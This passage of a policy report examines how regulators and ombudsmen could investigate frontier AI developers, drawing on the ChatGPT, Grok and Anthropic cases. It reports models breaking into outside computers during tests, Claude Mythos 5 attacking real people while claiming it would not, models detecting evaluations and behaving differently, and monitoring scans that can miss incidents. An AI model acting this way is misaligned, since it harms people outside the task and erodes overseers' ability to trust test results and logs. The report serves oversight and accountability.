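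A court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, according to PPC Land. Jurisdiction was an obvious ground for challenge. When the Garante first acted, OpenAI had no EU office that could trigger the one-stop shop, so any national authority could act. In February 2024, while the case was still open, OpenAI's Irish company took over responsibility for European users, and Ireland's authority became the lead regulator for later conduct. An annulment on this ground does not settle whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models, which is the question that matters most to other developers. Unless a higher court restores the fine, the case provides no binding answer to it.

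The March 2023 order had far more effect than the fine. OpenAI changed its service within a month, whereas the fine took another 20 months and a court then overturned it. But such an order works only if the company wants to stay in the country. It also suits faults that a developer can fix with a notice, a form or a question at sign-up, which are all much easier than removing one person's data from a trained model.

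The Garante could support its findings with evidence from outside the model. Anyone could read the privacy notice, or create an account to see whether OpenAI asked users their age. Dated internal documents could show whether the company had considered its legal basis before it began training. Even checking the complaint about inaccuracy only required someone to ask ChatGPT about real people and compare its answers with the facts.

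It is much harder to establish whether a model has retained someone's data. The European Data Protection Board wrote in a December 2024 opinion that authorities cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and must assess how likely it is that somebody could extract the data. Suppose a man asks OpenAI to delete his old address, and ChatGPT then refuses to give it. The refusal may come from a filter that blocks his name, while the model itself could still produce the address. To find out, an investigator would have to question the model many times in different ways, preferably with the filter switched off, which only the company can arrange.

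### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users replied to photographs of women on X by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, and some showed children. X first limited the function to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

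Two data protection authorities opened formal inquiries in February, after those changes. The UK's ICO announced on 3 February that it was investigating X's Irish company and xAI over their use of personal data in connection with Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's lead authority in the EU, followed on 17 February with an inquiry into, among other things, whether X had a legal basis for this use of people's data, had built in adequate protection and had carried out the required impact assessment. Opening an inquiry is not a finding that a company broke the law, and it is uncertain how far either inquiry had progressed by early December 2026.

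The public posts already showed that Grok produced such images. It is harder for a regulator to establish what the companies knew and did before they released the function. The table separates the evidence a regulator needs for each point from the evidence needed in the ChatGPT case.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Access to the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI tell people that it trained on their data? | Its privacy notices | No |
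| Did OpenAI identify a legal basis before training? | Dated internal documents | No |
| Can ChatGPT's model still reproduce deleted data? | Repeated tests without filters | Yes |
| Did Grok undress real people? | Public posts on X | No |
| Did the companies assess this risk before release? | Impact assessments, emails and test reports | No |
| Do Grok's new safeguards work? | Repeated tests of the current version | Yes, at least as a user |
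| Why did the earlier safeguards fail? | The old version, its filter settings and its logs | Yes |

An investigator who tests Grok's safeguards by trying to make it produce a sexualised image of a child could commit a crime if the attempt succeeds. A regulator could use photographs of adult volunteers instead, or require the company to run the tests and hand over the logs, but neither method fully covers sexualised images of children, which matter most. The results would also apply only to the version tested, so to investigate the January version, the regulator may have to rely on what the company kept.

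### What data protection law can reach

Supporters of using data protection law to investigate frontier AI can point to its reach. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they have no office there. Nearly every large language model was trained on text that contains personal data, so its developer can hardly claim that the law does not apply. Authorities can demand internal documents, and the Garante showed that they can act within days. In its December 2024 opinion, the Board also accepted that an authority may in some cases order the deletion of a model trained unlawfully, and few regulators of any kind have a stronger sanction on paper.

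The results so far are less impressive. The ChatGPT fine has been overturned, and Uber is still contesting all three of its fines. A European authority can send questions to a company in California, but it needs help from US authorities to inspect an American data centre. The one-stop shop also gives much of the work to the country where a company chooses to have its European office. For several large American companies that is Ireland, so the Irish authority needs enough specialists to examine their models.

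More staff and faster courts could reduce those enforcement problems. The more serious limit is that data protection law covers only personal data. This includes sexualised pictures of identifiable people, as in the Grok inquiries, but generally not pictures of people who do not exist, even if they are just as abusive. Other regulators have to deal with those. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission both opened their own cases about Grok in January 2026, under laws on online safety and digital platforms.

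Regulators in different fields that examine the same product also need to share their findings. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission for a legal basis that would let authorities in different fields exchange information. Without one, an authority investigating Grok's use of photographs might be unable to give a platform regulator a relevant test report.

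The GDPR protects more than privacy. An impact assessment has to consider the risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include discrimination and the loss of a job. This makes the law relevant to recruitment software, and it explains why the Dutch authority could investigate drivers' income. But a company has to carry out an assessment only if it processes personal data, and the assessment covers only the risks of that processing.

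Data protection law covers a model's dangers only where they involve personal data. If a developer trained a model on personal data from the web, an authority could ask where the data came from, whether people could object and whether the model reveals their addresses. If the answers were satisfactory, the authority would have no grounds to order a change, even if the model could still help a user make a poisonous gas. The law also doesn't cover a model deceiving its testers, unless the deception affects someone's data.

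Data protection law applies to some of the damage an AI agent could cause. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers and copied patient records, the hospital would normally have 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, which could investigate the hospital's security and perhaps the company that ran the agent. The authority would then have a strong claim to see the agent's logs, but only after the records had been copied. If an agent shut down a power station without touching any personal data, the authority would have no grounds to investigate.

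## Which of these methods carry over to frontier AI

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which a model had got into other organisations' computers without permission during a cybersecurity test. Each model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did, and identified three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, staff noticed that the search had missed a set, which contained the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

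A caseworker could follow most of this investigation. The evidence was in the company's files, the first search was incomplete, and staff found the gap when they had to prepare material for an outsider. The table compares what each method from the earlier cases needs with what an investigator would find at a frontier AI developer.

| Method | What it needs | What exists at a frontier developer | Does it carry over? |
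|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | People who know that a system harmed them | Users and others already harmed; nobody before a first disaster | For present harms |
| Compelled records | Dated documents and a legal right to see them | Emails, test reports and millions of transcripts; the right varies by country | Yes, where the law gives the right |
| Sworn interviews | Witnesses who risk punishment for lying | Engineers and managers, often abroad; a model cannot testify | For people |
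| Duty to assist | A law that binds staff or the company | Mostly voluntary agreements | Only if a parliament creates the duty |
| Reading code | Rules or points that a person can follow | Readable filters and monitoring programs; unreadable model weights | In small part |
| Sampling outputs | Faults common enough to turn up in a sample | Plenty of outputs, but the worst faults may be extremely rare | For common faults |
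| Outside experts | Specialists with access and no stake in the result | Few people, many with ties to the companies | Yes, with checks on conflicts |
| Burden of proof | A law that makes the developer justify its conduct | Written safety arguments that companies judge themselves | Yes, where the law assigns the burden |

### Documents, witnesses and the burden of proof

If managers released a model against the advice of their own testers, emails could prove it as clearly as the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt would have. An investigator wouldn't need to understand how the model works to read those emails, or to ask for the test reports on each version, the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and a list of the models that only the company's staff can use.

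Companies do not always publish such material in full. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's publication. Byrne put the transcript online in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A developer may have sound security reasons for redacting a passage, but a reader cannot check them. An authority with the right to demand the full text could check them, just as European authorities can now examine a claimed trade secret in confidence.

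Interviews also carry over, but only for human witnesses. During a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test through software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Investigators should therefore check the logs of what a model did rather than accept its account of what it would do.

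Putting the burden of proof on whoever runs an AI system could help most where technical evidence is hardest to get. The Dutch State lost the SyRI case largely because it kept its model secret and the law required it to justify the system. Anthropic already writes something like a justification. Its *Risk Report* (2026) defends eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. The report also lists ways the company could be wrong, for example if its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

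For each claim in a document like this, a lawyer can ask what evidence supports it and whether any internal email contradicts it. But Anthropic chose the claims and judged the evidence itself, and it had changed two of its danger thresholds since the previous report. The burden of proof would shift only if a law stopped the company from releasing a model until it had convinced somebody else.

### Weights, code and samples of output

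A frontier model has no equivalent of the nationality row in the Dutch childcare benefits scorecard. Each of its weights, the numbers set by training, may play a small part in answers about cooking, tax law and computer viruses, so an investigator with all the weights could not look up how the model treats foreigners or whether it would deceive its operator.

Researchers have tools that detect some patterns in a model's internal activity, but the results are partial and specialists have to interpret them. A caseworker could not check them with a calculator. Other parts of the system remain readable. Ordinary code may determine which requests a filter blocks and which transcripts a monitoring program examines, and an investigator with a programmer's help could compare that code with the company's public statements.

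Random samples are useful for finding common faults. A few hundred conversations would show roughly how often a town hall chatbot gives wrong advice about benefits. The Anthropic incidents were far rarer. If each of the four incidents took up one transcript out of 481 million, a random sample of 10,000 would have about one chance in 12,000 of including any of them.

Anthropic instead filtered the transcripts with a first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found all four known cases again, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many unknown cases it would catch. Anthropic also relied on its own model to assess its models' conduct. An oversight body could ask an outside expert to invent 50 incidents, mix them into the transcripts without telling the team that runs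 the scan, and count how many the scan finds. If the scan misses ten, that would be a reason to doubt that the real transcripts contain only four cases.

### Harm without a complainant

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, distinguishes between auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Nearly all of the experience that ombudsmen and courts have is in investigating afterwards. Complaints about Robodebt reached the Ombudsman while there was still time to protect others, but if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the first complaint might come after many people had died.

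Complaints still matter for harms that people can see, such as the pictures Grok altered. For harms they can't see, an oversight body needs reports of accidents and near misses, and tips from insiders. An engineer who knows that managers hid a test result is in much the same position as the informant who told the Dutch data protection authority about nationality data.

The UK has no general system for collecting such reports. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a letter published by the UK Parliament asked the government what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in British AI rules, including gaps in mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. That month, Burnham told MPs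 that developers should report incidents rapidly.

One weakness of a reporting duty is that the developer decides what counts as an incident. Even a company that wants to disclose its accidents can overlook one, as Anthropic did in its first search. An authority receiving these reports would therefore need the right to inspect the logs behind them and a way to check cases the company did not report.

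### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a scorecard, which gives the same points in a test as in a real application, a frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, much as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

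Anthropic has a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews the transcript of each test, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The 43% figure is consistent with the 96% figure because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting on that suspicion.

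The blogger, who writes as cheema, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. An investigator needs to know exactly that. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and reports that its model did something harmful in only six, or 0.6%. The regulator asks for the results in two groups:

| | Tests | Harmful behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suspected a test | 960 | 2 | 0.2% |
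| Model did not suspect a test | 40 | 4 | 10% |

If the model rarely treats ordinary use as a test, the 10% rate may predict its behavior there better than the 0.6% rate. The 10% figure is rough because it comes from only 40 tests, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. Those tests may also have differed in other ways, such as by offering more opportunities to do harm. Still, the regulator now has a good reason to ask for more realistic tests and for records of ordinary use.

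Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A company could dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model would have behaved properly had it known the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence anyway. They are right, since the people in the original incident were real. An oversight body can therefore treat harmful behaviour in a test as a serious warning, and give good behaviour little weight until the developer has shown that the model acts the same way when it does not suspect a test.

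Investigators may also lose some of the evidence they have now. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator can read it a little like an official's notes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people catch a model doing something undesirable and concluded that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

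### The pace of change

The Dutch data protection authority took 39 months from the first tip about childcare benefits, in April 2017, to its report in July 2020. The skills it needed to understand the risk model stayed the same during that time, but at a frontier developer they could change during such an investigation.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In November 2026, METR reported that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double almost eleven times in the 39 months between the tip and the report. If a model could handle one-hour tasks at the time of the tip, its successors would be able to handle tasks of about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, when the report came out. Nobody knows whether the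 trend will last that long. AISI told the Prime Minister in late November that it was highly uncertain but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

Even a quick investigation of an AI model can end after a newer model has appeared. METR published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its summary on Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. If Australia's Ombudsman had started examining Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and taken three months, as it did with Robodebt, its report would have come out after the Mythos 5.2 summary.

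Speed matters less for investigating a company's conduct than for assessing its latest model. If a company misled a regulator about a test in 2026, the finding will still be useful in 2029, perhaps with the same managers in charge. Investigators who have to work slowly should examine how a company decides on releases, handles warnings and keeps records, since these practices can outlast several models. To assess the safety of the latest model, they need an arrangement with testers who start work before its release. For urgent cases, they also need the power to impose temporary restrictions, as Italy's data protection authority did against ChatGPT within days.

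### The EU AI Office

In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the documents are not enough, or if a highly capable model may pose serious risks across the EU, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can request access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, or through other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

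The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. These powers cover most of what the ombudsmen in the earlier cases lacked. Because one office supervises these developers for the whole EU, the one-stop shop that sent the French drivers' complaint about Uber to the Netherlands does not apply.

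The 2026 amendments left this part of the Act largely unchanged. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not apply to general-purpose models, and the Commission's enforcement powers over them took effect on 2 August 2026.

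Those powers are only four months old, so there is little experience to judge them by. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only to build its next one, even though the most advanced models are often used internally first. A developer that disputes a fine can go to the EU's courts, which could take as long as Uber's appeals. The AI Office will need to get test results early, while the tested model is still in use.

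### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain started with technical skill and has not yet added the legal powers. AISI has said it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. These figures date from before its current director took over, but they put AISI on a much larger scale than the six-person AI department of France's data protection authority.

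*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and notes that it has attracted excellent specialists while paying less than private companies. An oversight body that cannot match a developer's salaries may still be able to recruit if it offers early access to the most advanced models and colleagues who understand them.

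That access depends on the companies' goodwill, because AISI cannot compel them to share a model. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, and the minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a company had refused. AISI also cannot stop a release. In a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's work had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images.

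MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has proposed a separate regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for releasing a model. One risk is that companies would then send AISI only what the law requires, through their lawyers, and stop discussing unfinished work with its researchers. But the Australian Ombudsman also relied on informal requests in 2017, and officials withheld the most important document. Parliament could give the power to compel access to a regulator and leave AISI to work with companies by agreement. A company that stopped cooperating would then face a formal demand.

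Testing frontier models is also dangerous. The attack by Mythos 5 happened during AISI's own test, after staff gave agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing its test design. An ombudsman's office that ran such tests with one borrowed engineer could cause the harm it was meant to investigate.

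### Auditors hired by the companies

The US government has asked AI companies to hire their own auditors. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

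Hired auditors can start without waiting for a new law or public body. They can specialise, work for several companies and spend months at each. Listed companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts, and investors still find those audits useful. But the law requires those audits, and a regulator can punish an auditor who does them badly. Under the accord, a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions may be able to find another auditor.

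The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, finished its framework for algorithms before using it to judge any system. The auditors can use January to learn how the companies work, but a contract signed in December may not provide for all the access that the standards later require.

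METR's evaluations are one example of a voluntary arrangement. For its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview with an Anthropic employee, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Most of the evidence therefore came from the company. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR was not paid for either evaluation, which removes one conflict of interest.

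It is reasonable to let a company review a draft report to correct errors or remove dangerous details. But Australian officials used this kind of review in the Robodebt investigation to "co-write" the Ombudsman's report, and a reader who sees only the final text cannot tell which changes corrected errors and which were concessions. An auditor could guard against this by keeping the first draft and a list of every change the company requested, and giving both to a regulator.

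*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. Such labels would let a minister or an insurer see how much an audit covered. Ten days of access and one interview would probably rank near the bottom. Burnham has suggested going further by placing independent experts inside the companies. They would see far more than a visitor would, but they might come to share their hosts' assumptions, so whoever appoints them should also pay them and rotate them regularly.

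### Overseeing the overseers

Ombudsmen, audit offices and parliamentary committees can also investigate the bodies that regulate AI. The European Ombudsman did this in a case about technical standards for the AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. A company that follows such a standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the law, so the standard's drafters have considerable influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, complained that the Commission was not doing enough to make the process open and accountable, according to the opening letter in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

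Besides questioning the Commission, the Ombudsman inspected its files. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* shows that these included documents the Commission had obtained from the standards organisations. An ombudsman with no direct power over a private body can thus see some of its papers through the public body that supervises it. An ombudsman could see a frontier developer's papers through the AI Office in the same way, although the Commission would probably treat much of that material as confidential.

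The Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the organisations accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested ways to get the organisations to work more openly. The inquiry took 14 months from opening to decision, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development but fast enough to influence standards that companies will use for years.

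Her staff did not establish whether the standards would make AI safer, and a reader could easily mistake "no maladministration" for approval of the standards themselves. Australia's minister similarly cited the Ombudsman's first Robodebt report as approval of the scheme. An ombudsman who examines only a regulator's procedure should therefore say plainly, in both the summary and the full decision, that nobody has checked the technical content.

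These standards mainly concern high-risk systems, but a second inquiry is closer to frontier AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Ombudsman opened it on 19 February 2026 to examine possible discrepancies between the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act and the code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow. She also asked how the Commission was deciding whether to give the code general validity across the EU. Lawyers can compare two texts and ask why they differ, and may find that officials gave developers an easier rule than Parliament intended.

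AISI needs this kind of scrutiny as well. In a September 2026 letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, committee chair Byrne complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, which MPs needed for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. The MPs could not repeat AISI's tests, but they could ask which companies had refused access, which warnings AISI had passed to ministers, and what the ministers had done about them.
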